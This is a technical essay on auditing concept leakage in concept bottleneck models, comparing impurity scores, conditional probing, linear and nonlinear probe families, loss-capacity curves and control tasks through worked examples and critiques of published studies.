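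The ranking is right, but both values are inaccurate. The clean units hold no extra information and should score 0. Sampling noise shifts each AUC slightly up or down, and squaring makes every shift count as impurity, so an error of about 0.02 per entry is enough to produce 4.69%. Each impure unit determines all five factors, so an ideal probe would exceed the baseline by 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 in every off-diagonal entry, for a score of 75%. The probe they used, a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, evidently missed most of this information, although they report that wider layers hardly changed the score on another dataset.

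Squaring also makes missing information count the same as excess information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended this, since they define impurity as a departure from the true factors in either direction, but it is awkward in a leakage audit. If five units output pure noise and their factors are independent, every diagonal entry falls short by ½ and the score is 45%, twice the score of the units built to encode everything. Keeping the table of signed differences solves this, because positive entries indicate leakage and negative ones indicate poor learning. Parisini and colleagues set negative differences to zero in their own leakage scores.

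They also report that the OIS, the older score they found so variable between runs, is well above zero for hard models, sometimes as high as for soft models that leak. They count this as a fault in the score because they treat hard models as free of leakage. But a hard unit's mistakes can legitimately raise the score, either by leaking a little information or by losing information about the unit's own factor. The criticism is still reasonable, because we can't tell from a single number whether the cause was one of these or noise.

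### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline can hide a leak even when every AUC is exact. Suppose that half of 100 birds have red wings, half have black beaks, and the two traits match (both present or both absent) in 80 birds. The true wing colour then predicts beak colour correctly for 80 birds. Suppose also that a hard wing unit makes 16 mistakes, split evenly between the wing colours, with 8 among the 80 matching birds and 8 among the other 20. Used as a beak detector, the unit is right for 72 of the matching birds and for 8 of the others, where a mistake about the wings gives the right beak colour. The total is again 80, so the difference from the baseline is zero.

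Yet the unit does add something. Where its output contradicts the true wing colour, the beak is as likely to match the wings as not. Where the two agree, the beak matches six times in seven, compared with four times in five overall. With U for the unit, C for its assigned factor and D for the held-out factor, mutual information splits the subtraction into two parts:

I(U; D) − I(C; D) = I(U; D | C) − I(C; D | U)

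The first term on the right is the information the unit adds when the true wing colour is already known, and the second is the information the true wing colour adds when the unit's value is already known. Both are 0.065 bits here, so the left-hand side is zero. *In Defense of Information Leakage* defines leakage as the left-hand side, so by its definition this unit has none. If leakage instead means information beyond what the true value gives, the first term measures it. The two definitions agree when the unit determines its own factor perfectly, because the second term is then zero.

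*Conditional probing* gives a simple way to estimate the first term. One trains a probe on the baseline and the unit together, [C; U], and another on the baseline with the unit replaced by zeros, [C; 0], then subtracts the second performance from the first. Any constant would do in place of the zeros, which only keep the number of inputs the same. If log-loss is the measure of performance, the result estimates the *conditional V-information*:

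I_V(U → D | C) = H_V(D | C) − H_V(D | C, U)

For the 100 birds, a logistic probe finds the full 0.065 bits, and its AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Its accuracy stays at 80%, so an auditor who compared only accuracies would miss the leak.

*Conditional probing* applied the method to ELMo, an older language model with a layer of plain word vectors and two context-sensitive layers above it. When the word vectors' score was subtracted, the lower of these two layers appeared to give 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech and the upper one 0.16. Conditioning on the word vectors gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word vectors already supplied. For sentiment, the lower layer's conditional figure was slightly smaller than its subtracted one (0.17 against 0.18). Perfectly fitted linear probes can't produce this result, because a probe on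 both the layer and the word vectors can always give the word vectors zero weight. Differences of 0.01 bits in these results are therefore probably noise.

Conditioning can also make a weak probe much more sensitive. A logistic probe got only 0.0007 bits about beaks from the earlier wing unit, whose outputs were 0.01, 0.04, 0.96 and 0.99. If the probe also receives the true wing colour, it can subtract 0.95 from the output for red-winged birds, which leaves 0.04 for every black beak and 0.01 for every other one. With no limit on its weights, it then gets the full bit. This shows that the leak is present, but the score measures what a probe can extract when it is given the exact wing colour.

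The same sensitivity can produce false reports of leakage if the probe class is too weak to estimate the baseline correctly. Suppose the assigned factor is size, coded 0, 1 or 2 for equally common small, medium and large birds, and the held-out factor is true only of medium birds. Size determines the held-out factor completely, so the true baseline is 0.92 bits and no unit can add information. But a logistic probe's output can only rise with size or only fall, so it estimates the baseline at zero. Now suppose a unit depends only on size and outputs 0, 1.1 and 2 for the three sizes. A probe that receives both inputs can subtract size from the unit's output, leaving 0.1 for medium birds and 0 for the rest. With arbitrarily large weights, it recovers all 0.92 bits, and the auditor would wrongly report severe leakage from the unit.

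Coding size as three yes-or-no inputs prevents this, because the logistic probe can then assign each size its own probability. A single yes-or-no factor doesn't need recoding. With several factors in the baseline, the problem returns because a linear probe can't represent every way they combine.

Wrong labels lower the baseline too, and a stronger probe won't fix this. If annotators mislabel the wing colour of one bird in ten at random, the recorded wing colour in the earlier example predicts the beak for only 74 birds in 100. A unit that tracks the real wing colour perfectly predicts the beak for 80. The unit will therefore appear to leak about 0.1 bits, only because it is more accurate than the labels.

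### Leakage spread over several units

Testing one unit at a time misses leakage that appears only when units are combined. Suppose small variations in one unit's output encode whether a photograph has a light background, and small variations in another's encode whether it has either both a light background and a black beak or neither. If half of the black-beaked birds and half of the others have light backgrounds, neither unit alone gives any information about the beak, but the two together determine it.

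Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the *niche impurity score* for such cases. For each factor and each threshold β between 0 and 1, the *niche* is the set of units whose absolute correlation with the factor exceeds β. A small network predicts the factor from the units outside the niche, and its AUC is the niche impurity. (One clause of the formal definition instead masks the units outside the niche, but the surrounding explanation makes the intention clear.) The score is the average niche impurity over all factors and thresholds. A value of 0.5 is supposed to mean that the units outside the niche carry no information about the factor.

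The score subtracts no true-factor baseline, so correlated factors raise it without any leakage. The artificial clean units scored 66%, not far below the 72% of the impure ones. Much of that 66% is legitimate: with correlations of 0.25, the true values of four factors together predict the fifth with an AUC of about 0.65. Parisini and colleagues found high values for hard models on every dataset they tried. In a recent benchmark on CUB, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report 65% for hard models under both joint and independent training. A score in the mid-sixties is therefore weak evidence of leakage. (Their two impurity scores for the soft joint model match, digit for digit, those of the artificial clean units from 2023, so that row needs checking before anyone relies on it.)

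The thresholds introduce errors even when the factors are independent. Once β exceeds the correlation between a unit and its own factor, that unit falls outside the niche, and the network can predict the factor directly from it. A unit that strongly leaks another factor falls inside that factor's niche and is excluded from the test. Suppose a hard unit assigned to one factor has correlation *r* with a second, and both the unit and the second factor are true half the time. The unit can raise the AUC for the second factor by *r*/2, but it is included at only a share 1 − *r* of the thresholds, so it adds about *r*(1 − *r*)/2 to that factor's average. This contribution is largest at *r* = 0.5 and falls to zero for a perfect copy, which may help explain why Parisini and colleagues found that the score tended to fall as leakage rose.

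Conditional probing also works for groups of units without these problems. A test of whether several units jointly leak beak colour gives one probe the units and the true values of their assigned factors, and gives the other the same true values with zeros in place of the units. The group excludes any unit assigned to beak colour. The baseline then includes all the information about beak colour that the other factors legitimately provide together.

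### Computing the baseline in practice

1. **Split the data by source.** Use examples that the network did not train on, and keep all photographs of one bird, or all X-rays of one patient, on the same side of the split. Otherwise a flexible probe can recognise a bird from its unit values and repeat the beak colour it saw in training. The true wing colour can't identify a bird, so this error inflates only the score of the probe that receives the unit, and subtraction won't remove it. If the conclusion has to hold for new species, split by species.

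2. **Prepare the assigned factor.** Give each of its possible values a separate yes-or-no input. Relabel a sample of examples to estimate the error rate, because mislabelled factors make clean units look leaky.

3. **Train both probes in the same way.** Fit one on [C; U] and the other on [C; 0], with the same probe class, training examples and search over regularisation settings. A strong probe on the unit and a weak one on the baseline would mix leakage with the difference between the probes. Other estimators need the same care: Parisini and colleagues warn that estimates of mutual information have biases that depend on the number of dimensions, so one shouldn't subtract the estimate for a single true value from the estimate for a whole vector.

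4. **Check the baseline by counting.** Within each value of the assigned factor, the frequency of the held-out factor in the training data gives the best available prediction from C. If the [C; 0] probe has a clearly higher log-loss on the test data than these frequencies do, it is too weak or badly trained.

5. **Subtract on the test data and keep the sign.** Report the result for each unit and held-out factor in bits, together with the two AUCs, before averaging anything.

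6. **Measure the noise.** Shuffle the unit's values among examples with the same value of the assigned factor, then retrain the [C; U] probe. Shuffling preserves the unit's relation to its own factor but breaks any further link to the held-out one. Several repeats show what range of scores a clean unit would get from this probe and this amount of data.

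## Choosing between linear and nonlinear probes

Subtracting a baseline removes what a unit legitimately carries about a held-out factor, but the amount that remains still depends on the class of probe. On a single unit, the classes differ in the shape of the curve they can fit, where the curve gives the predicted probability of the held-out factor at each output of the unit. (A ReLU unit, in the table below, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise.)

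| Probe | Curve it can fit on one unit | Changes between "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Only rises or only falls | 1 |
| Logistic regression on powers of the output up to *m* | A polynomial passed through a sigmoid | up to *m* |
| Network with one hidden layer of *h* ReLU units | Straight segments with up to *h* bends, passed through a sigmoid | up to *h* + 1 |
| Tree with *m* thresholds | A staircase with *m* + 1 steps | up to *m* |

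Random forests average many trees grown on random samples of the data. Boosted trees add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. When the input is a single unit, both produce step functions with many steps.

Some designs, such as concept embedding models, give each factor a group of neurons. A linear probe on such a group takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies one threshold, so its boundary is a hyperplane (a line for two neurons, a plane for three). A decision tree splits on one neuron at a time, so its boundary runs in steps parallel to the axes. A neural network's boundary can bend in any direction.

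### What a gap between the classes shows

A linear probe is easy to train properly because the log-loss of logistic regression has no poor local minima where an optimiser can get stuck. A low score therefore usually reflects the unit rather than a bad training run. The probe fits only two parameters per unit, so it also needs little data and can memorise little of it. But it misses any pattern that doesn't steadily rise or fall. For example, Lockhart and colleagues reported a unit whose middling values marked one label and whose extreme values marked the other.

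A nonlinear probe can find patterns that a linear probe misses, so it suits an auditor who has to certify that a unit encodes no other factors. A linear probe is the cautious choice for an auditor who claims that a unit encodes another factor in an easily usable form, because a strong nonlinear probe could recover that factor even if it were hard to use.

Running both probes takes little work, and the gap between their scores is informative after subtracting each probe class's own baseline. If the nonlinear probe scores higher on fresh data, the unit encodes the held-out factor in a form that a single slope can't capture. If the linear probe scores higher, the nonlinear probe has a problem, usually too little data or poor training, because a network or a deep tree can closely approximate any logistic curve. If both scores are near zero, either the unit carries no information about the factor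 or both probes missed it. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how the probes score on a unit with a leak of known size.

### Sixteen hidden bands

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built five impure units that allow such a test. Each unit has one range of outputs near 0 and another near 1. Within each range, 16 bands, each only 0.003 wide, encode the other four factors.

Some of the hidden factors are much harder to read than others. The code assigns binary numbers to the 16 combinations, so the most coarsely coded factor determines whether the output falls in the lower or upper half of a range, while the most finely coded one alternates from each band to the next. As the output goes from 0 to 1, the coarsest factor's value changes 3 times, the next two change 7 and 15 times, and the finest changes 31 times.

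A perfect probe would give an impurity score of about 75%, since its AUC of 1 for each hidden factor is 0.42 above the true-factor baseline of 0.58. The 32-unit network that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used as a probe gave only 22.58%. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, typically 0.13 above the baseline, which is less than a third of the margin a perfect probe would reach.

A logistic probe should have scored higher. Any rising curve ranks the examples by the unit's raw output, so its AUC can be calculated by counting. For the coarsest factor, the AUC is the probability that a random positive example (where the factor is true) has a higher output than a random negative one. In 58% of cases, the unit's assigned factor is also true for the positive example, so its output is in the top half of the upper range, above every negative example. In the other 42%, its output is in the top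 half of the lower range, above only the 58% of negative examples whose assigned factor is also false. The AUC is therefore 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.58, or 0.82. Similar counting gives about 0.74, 0.69 and 0.67 for the other three factors, and an impurity score of about 29%.

(Measured in bits, the logistic probe would gain almost nothing over the baseline, for the same reason as with the wing unit.)

The network can also fit a rising curve, so its lower score suggests a training problem. The probes trained for 25 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 128. If all 3,000 examples in this test were split 80–20 as usual, each probe took about 475 steps. Within those steps, it had to place at least 30 of its 32 possible bends precisely to follow the finest factor.

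The probe's initial parameters may have made this impossible. If they kept the default settings of TensorFlow, the library they used, every bend starts at an input of 0. About half of the hidden units would then have negative weights, output 0 for every positive input, and never receive a learning signal. Subtracting the mean from the probed unit's output before training avoids this.

A fully grown decision tree would probably have read the code almost perfectly. It adds thresholds until each leaf contains only one answer, which would take at most 31 thresholds here. The 2,400 training examples would average 75 per band.

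Some older scores were too coarse to detect the leak. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calculated the mutual information gap by dividing each unit's outputs into 20 bins, and it came to 99.93% for both the clean and the impure units. With outputs from 0 to 1, each bin is 0.05 wide, the same as the whole range that holds the 16 bands. All the bands in a range therefore fell into one bin, which removed the leak before the score was calculated.

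### When a wider probe changes nothing

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues checked whether their scores depended on the size of the probe. They trained two joint models, one passing on probabilities and the other logits, on a version of dSprites (a dataset of simple shapes) with independent factors. As they widened the probe's hidden layer, the oracle impurity score levelled off at about 32 hidden units. The niche impurity score, which uses a probe with two hidden layers, levelled off at about 16 units per layer. They concluded that others can use the scores without tuning the probe.

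The sweep supports only the narrower conclusion that widening this kind of network, trained this way, didn't change the scores on these two models. It did not include the hand-coded units, on which a probe of the recommended size missed most of the leak. Scores can plateau because the probe has recovered all the available information, or because something other than width limits it. Extra hidden units let the probe fit a function with more bends, but they don't lengthen the training, rescale the input or add data.

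Changing the family of probe is a better check than changing its size, and planting a leak is better still. One can do this by shuffling a real unit's outputs among examples with the same value of the assigned factor, which removes any existing leak, and then adding a small shift that depends on the held-out factor. One then reduces the shift until the probe no longer detects it. The smallest shift detected, such as 0.01 in the unit's output, gives a detection limit for any result of "no leakage found". A second series of tests should hide the factor in alternating bands, since a probe that detects a tiny steady shift may still miss these.

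### Three estimators on planted leakage

Makonnen and colleagues planted leakage on a larger scale to find out which classifier measures it best. Their target was leakage about the task label through the whole bottleneck,

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where Y is the label, C the true factor values and Ĉ the units' outputs. As in conditional probing, they compared a classifier trained on C with one trained on C and Ĉ together.

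Each artificial example began as a list of 500 or 2,500 random features. The first *b* features set the probabilities of 50 or 200 yes-or-no factors, and the rest formed a leakage term. Each unit's output was the sigmoid of a sum of both parts and some noise. A small random network then turned the true factors and the leakage term into probabilities for five labels. Raising *b* moves features out of the leakage term, so a good estimate of leakage should fall as *b* rises. The experiments covered 30 values of *b* with 500, 2,000 and 10,000 examples and two noise levels. Each result was the average of five runs.

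The classifiers were a network with one hidden layer, a random forest and XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. Log-loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so Makonnen and colleagues applied *temperature scaling*, which divides a classifier's logits by one fitted number. This makes overconfident probabilities less extreme without changing the predicted label.

XGBoost's estimates fell most clearly as *b* rose and were rarely negative, though they fluctuated with high noise and many factors. The network did reasonably well with low noise but became erratic with high noise. The random forest's estimates were often negative and generally small, and they hardly varied with the planted leakage. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to poor probability estimates and overfitting.

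The estimates could go negative because the two classifiers were fitted separately. In theory, the classifier that also receives the units can do no worse than the other, since it can ignore them. In practice it has twice as many inputs and can fit noise in them. With 500 examples, of which 70% were for training, it had 350 examples for 100 or 400 inputs, and the test set had only 75. (The paper places the negative estimates in the "smallest dataset setting (d=500)", but *d* is its symbol for the number of features, so it is unclear whether few examples or few features were responsible.)

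Mixing the two classifiers' predictions, with a weight chosen on validation data, is a better safeguard against negative estimates than temperature scaling. If the classifier that receives the units gets zero weight, the mixture equals the baseline, so the estimate can't fall below zero apart from sampling noise. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent negative estimates, because at a very high temperature a classifier gives every label the same probability, which is worse than predicting from the true factors. Makonnen and colleagues suggest investigating a single combined estimator.

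XGBoost's advantage may partly come from the form of the input. If the features have unit variance, the sum inside the sigmoid has a standard deviation of about 22 with 500 features, and about two-thirds of the outputs lie within 0.0001 of 0 or 1. A network can hardly distinguish 0.0001 from 0.00000001, whereas a tree can place a threshold between them. Giving the network logits instead would test this explanation. The form of the input can't be the whole explanation, because the random forest can also place such thresholds and it did worst.

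The experiment supports using XGBoost to detect changes in leakage across a wide bottleneck. It doesn't show that XGBoost finds all the leakage, because the design fixes the order of the leakage levels but not their true size in bits. It also didn't test single units, which give a probe far fewer inputs to overfit.

### Boosted trees on residuals

In some tests, linear and nonlinear probes give opposite answers. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied networks that predict molecular properties. He tested how much they encode about a molecule's geometry (how its atoms are arranged) beyond its composition (which elements it contains, and in what proportions). For 2,000 small organic molecules, he fitted a linear regression from six composition features to the network's activations and kept the residuals, the part the regression didn't explain.

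As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from the residuals. Ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, gave an R² of about −0.003 for every model, while boosted trees gave between 0.68 and 0.95. He calls the higher scores inflated, because the trees reconstruct a signal he had projected out, and recommends linear probes for residuals.

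On a rival reading, the trees found information that was really there. Steier himself notes that linear regression removes only the linear part of composition, so the residuals keep nonlinear functions of it. A small example shows that either reading can be right. Suppose birds come in four equally common sizes, numbered 0 to 3, and we fit a straight line from size to each unit's output:

| Size | Soft unit | Residual | Hard unit | Residual |
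|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.1 |

Both sets of residuals have zero correlation with size, so a linear probe gets an R² of 0. Both also have a different value for each size, so a tree with three thresholds recovers the size exactly. The soft unit's output already identified the size, so the information in its residuals came from the unit. The hard unit's output contained only one bit about size, but its residuals contain two. The extra bit came from the subtraction, which uses the bird's true size.

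Steier also subtracts a multiple of each test molecule's true composition, so the trees' scores could come from the network's activations or from the subtraction. The scores show that the residuals contain composition, but not how much of it was in the activations. Calling them inflated is therefore fair if the residuals are supposed to describe what the network encodes. But the linear probe's near-zero score is no evidence that the information is gone, because a least-squares fit guarantees that result on the data it is fitted to, whatever the residuals contain.

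An auditor can avoid the problem by using conditional probing, which subtracts nothing from the unit. A nonlinear probe is safe there as long as it is well fitted both with and without the unit. Another option is to hold the confounding factor fixed. Steier did this by comparing isomers, molecules that share a formula but differ in structure, so composition can't help any probe, linear or not, tell them apart. He trained a linear classifier to predict which of two isomers has the larger gap between two of its electronic energy levels. Across 38,784 pairs, it was 66.5% to 94.6% accurate using the residuals, depending on the network, and 52.5% accurate using the composition part.

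### Hiding a factor from linear probes

*Concept erasure* changes a representation so that probes can no longer predict an unwanted factor from it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure what remains with a linear probe, as is usual in this field. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. They adjusted the representation until linear probes could barely predict the background, and their measure of linear leakage fell from 80.22% to 4.26%. The lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background rose from 56.54% to 71.17%.

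They also report that rearranging the representation before applying other erasure methods raised this worst-group accuracy by 21.89 points on average, with comparable leakage as measured by a linear probe. Their method lowers the score of one linear probe, so a low score from another linear probe is close to what it was designed to produce. Xu and colleagues found with fairness data that when features are trained to hide an attribute from one class of probes, another class can still recover it. Pont and Garth therefore add stronger tests, including nonlinear probes and "oracle-conditioned" linear ones.

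Low linear leakage overall doesn't imply low leakage within each task class or to a nonlinear probe, as a variation on the wing unit shows. Suppose the task is to tell whether a bird has red wings, and the unwanted factor is a black beak. For birds without red wings, the unit outputs 0.01 if the beak is black and 0.04 if not. For birds with red wings, it outputs 0.99 if the beak is black and 0.96 if not. The average output is 0.5 for both beak colours, so the best logistic probe makes the same prediction whatever the unit outputs. It recovers zero bits about beak colour and has an AUC of 0.5.

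A logistic probe separates the beak colors perfectly among red-winged birds, and also among the other birds, but with the opposite slope. On all the birds together, a decision tree needs only two thresholds because the black beaks are at both ends of the unit's range. An auditor who reports only the overall linear score would miss this leak. Fitting the linear probe separately within each class detects it with little computation, but a leak that forms bands within a class still requires a nonlinear probe.

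### Linear probes on wide embeddings

A linear probe can be powerful when applied to a large group of neurons. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden variables through 256 random cosine functions and then through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables with an R² of nearly 1. The network had learned nothing about them, but a weighted sum of so many random curves can approximate most smooth functions.

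The hidden layer of a network probe computes many nonlinear functions of a unit's output, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. If the neurons in an assigned group already compute such functions, a linear probe on the group can do the same job as a nonlinear probe on one neuron. Readers therefore need to know the number of inputs and the limits on the weights to judge how strong a linear probe is.

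Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the regression in reverse, to measure what share of the activations' variance the hidden variables explain. At a width of 1,024, the share was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 for the untrained network. For an assigned group, a low reverse score shows that the held-out factor linearly explains little of the activity. The group may still encode the factor, because a small part of the activity can be enough to reveal it, and a factor encoded along a curve also scores low. For a single unit, the reverse R² adds nothing because it is the same squared correlation as the forward R².

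### Reporting a range of probes

An auditor can report scores for a series of probes with different capacities instead of choosing one. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) plot the test loss of the best probe at each level of capacity and call the result the *loss-capacity curve*. Capacity might be the maximum depth of a tree or the number of parameters a network has beyond those of a linear probe. The lowest point on the curve measures how much information the best probe in the series extracts, and the curve's shape shows how much capacity that takes.

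They summarise the shape with a score called *explicitness*:

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ\*)].

Here κ₁ and κ_T are the lowest and highest capacities, ℓ_b is the loss of a baseline guess, and ℓ\* is the best possible loss. A is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the representation's lowest loss, up to the capacity where the curve reaches that line. A score of 1 means the weakest probe does as well as any other. The score is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value.

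We can probe the original wing unit, whose outputs were 0.01, 0.04, 0.96 and 0.99, with trees of one, two and three thresholds. For wing colour, one threshold brings the loss to zero, so E is 1. For beak colour, the losses are 0.689, 0.5 and 0 bits. The area under the loss curve is 0.844 and the denominator is 1, so E is about 0.16. Both colours can be fully recovered from the unit's output, but beak colour is much harder to read.

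But explicitness alone would mislead an auditor. A unit that carries no information about beaks has the same loss at every capacity, so A is zero and E is 1, just as for a perfectly readable factor. The auditor also needs the lowest loss, and the full curve of loss against capacity is more useful than either number. For a leakage test, the most useful plot has two curves, one for probes given both the true value and the unit, and one for probes given only the true value. The distance between the curves at each capacity is the conditional V-information for that class of probe.

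Eastwood and colleagues compared several representations of two image datasets, one of a robot arm and one of cars. The representations included the raw pixels, the outputs of trained networks, and two artificial versions of the true factors, one with added noise and one that mixed the factors in weighted sums. Weak probes did well on the noisy factors, but probes with enough capacity did better on other representations, because no probe can restore the information that noise destroys.

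They found that how easily a probe can read the factors depends on its family as well as its capacity. On the robot-arm images, the mixed factors had an explicitness of 1.0 for networks, which can undo the mixing with one linear layer, but only 0.72 for random forests, which have to approximate slanted boundaries with steps. Raw pixels scored 0.82 for networks, 0.80 for forests, and 0.44 for linear classifiers applied to random wave-like functions of the pixels. Two auditors who each published a full curve could therefore disagree if they used different families.

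In their tests, explicitness predicted how well weak probes performed on new tasks. Across 30 representations, the correlation was 0.96 for networks and 0.88 for forests. The tasks were simple functions of the same factors, so this was a fairly easy test.

Capacity is hard to measure for network probes. A linear probe has more parameters on a wide representation than on a narrow one, although both count as having zero excess capacity. This may be why the explicitness of autoencoders (networks trained to compress and rebuild images) rose from 0.74 with 5 outputs to 0.93 with 500. Switching between a logarithmic and a linear scale of capacity also changed the scores, though the ranking stayed much the same except for raw pixels with network probes. Trees on a single unit avoid most of these problems because one can measure their capacity by counting thresholds.

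### Which nonlinear family to use

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* warned about probes that can approximate any function, but some limited nonlinear families might be less arbitrary than others. One criterion is that a score shouldn't change when the representation is rewritten in an equivalent form. Pont and Garth prove that their scores based on least-squares probes stay the same under any invertible affine change, such as rotating the space of activations, rescaling the neurons or adding constants, because the probe adjusts its weights to compensate.

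Polynomial probes also have this property, and they can read nonlinear patterns. If we replace each input of a polynomial of degree *m* with a weighted sum of new inputs plus a constant, the result is still a polynomial of degree at most *m*. The polynomials of degree at most *m* therefore form an affine-invariant class, and raising *m* gives a series of probes that starts with linear ones. On the wing unit, degree 3 is enough to read the beak exactly, since the answer changes three times. A network with a fixed number of hidden units has the same invariance, because its first-layer weights and biases can compensate for the change of inputs.

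These guarantees hold for the best probe in the class when its weights are unrestricted. A ridge penalty breaks the invariance, because if a neuron's activations are divided by ten, the probe needs a weight ten times larger to make the same predictions, which increases the penalty. Standardising each neuron beforehand corrects for rescaling but not for every mixture of neurons. Polynomials also become unwieldy, since a degree-3 polynomial on 16 neurons already has 969 coefficients, and reading the finest factor in the band test would take degree 31 on a single unit.

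Trees are not affine-invariant when there are several neurons, as the forests' trouble with mixed factors showed. But they are invariant to replacing a neuron's output with any strictly increasing function of it, because the same splits remain available. A logistic probe found thirty times as many bits about the beak when it received the wing unit's logit instead of its probability, but a tree would find the same amount either way.

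A probe should be invariant to whatever is arbitrary in the representation. For a single assigned unit, training fixes the axis, but the choice to record its output as a probability or a logit is arbitrary. This favours trees, which are invariant to that choice, with a logistic probe for comparison. In a concept embedding, training ties the factor to the whole group of neurons, and individual neurons need not mean anything. An affine-invariant family, such as low-degree polynomials or small networks, is easier to defend there because the result won't depend on how the group divides its activity among neurons.

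## Control tasks and selectivity

When a flexible probe predicts a factor well, researchers often worry that the probe learned the task with little help from the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking this by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels and measuring how well it does.

Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, which turns each word in a sentence into a vector. The real task was to predict the word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from its vector. For the *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can then predict the tags in new sentences, except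 for words it has never seen. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. A probe that can store arbitrary tags for most of the vocabulary could have stored the real ones too, so Hewitt and Liang regard the linear probe's score as better evidence about ELMo.

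They tried six ways to limit the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked well, as the table shows. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped, but only at some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not reliably help. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech.

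Selectivity and accuracy can favour different probes. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The control task attached each word to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word, using a rule chosen at random for that word. A network with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but got only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that one might still choose the network, because the simpler probe seems unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure.

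### Shuffled labels and fixed labels

ELMo is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current language models, but the method is still in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, put control-task baselines first in their list of standards for probing. They describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but omit the requirement that the same word always gets the same label. Without that requirement, a probe could not memorise anything that would help it on new data.

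In *label shuffling*, every example gets its own random label. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this test for probes that sort the internal states of 13 language models into three classes. With shuffled labels, the average accuracy was 33.2%, close to chance. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes depend on meaningful labels and don't simply separate arbitrary classes. But a lookup table that had memorised every training example would also have scored about a third, because nothing predicts a random label on a new example. Label shuffling tests for false positives. A score clearly above chance would reveal a fault in the procedure, such as test examples in the training set, but a score at chance doesn't show that the probe is weak.

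Fixed random labels help measure a probe's capacity to memorize only if the same items appear in both the training and test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark one fixed random answer and treated above-chance accuracy as a sign of probe capacity. If each question supplies only one example, cross-validation never tests the probe on a question it was trained on, so even a probe that memorized every training label would score at chance.

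Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both kinds of control. They took a language model's internal states as it wrote out its reasoning and copied each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained a linear probe to predict which states would make the second run's answer correct. States from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gave all states at a given position the same random label. The other shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

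For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the true labels, 0.615 with a fixed random label per position and 0.552 with labels shuffled within each position. So the probes could recognise positions and memorise labels for them to some extent, but neither this nor the success rates came close to explaining the AUC with the true labels. Shuffling within a position serves the same purpose as shuffling a unit's values within each value of its assigned factor, which gives the noise range for a leakage test.

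### Counting labellings on an assigned unit

A control task for an assigned unit must attach its random labels to something that recurs, as words do in text. The natural choice is the combination of factor values. Suppose the assigned factor is red wings and the held-out factors are a black beak and a light background, all independent and each true of half the photographs. These three yes-or-no factors give 8 combinations. A coin flip for each combination sets the label of every photograph that shows it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings.

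How many of these a probe can reproduce depends on the unit as well as the probe. Take a leaky unit that gives each combination its own value, and arrange the eight values in order. A probe with one threshold can give all eight the same label, which accounts for 2 labellings. It can also switch labels once, at any of the seven gaps and in either direction, which adds 14 and makes 16. With three thresholds, it can switch up to three times, for a total of

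2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128.

Seven thresholds are enough for all 256.

A clean hard unit outputs 1 for red wings and 0 otherwise. Four combinations share each output, so a probe of any capacity must give all four the same label. It can therefore reproduce only 4 of the 256 labellings. The table also gives the accuracy of the best probe of each kind, averaged over all 256.

| Unit and probe | Labellings reproduced exactly | Average control accuracy |
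|---|---|---|
| Clean hard unit, any probe | 4 | 68.8% |
| Leaky unit, one threshold | 16 | 78.9% |
| Leaky unit, three thresholds | 128 | 93.0% |
| Leaky unit, seven thresholds | 256 | 100% |

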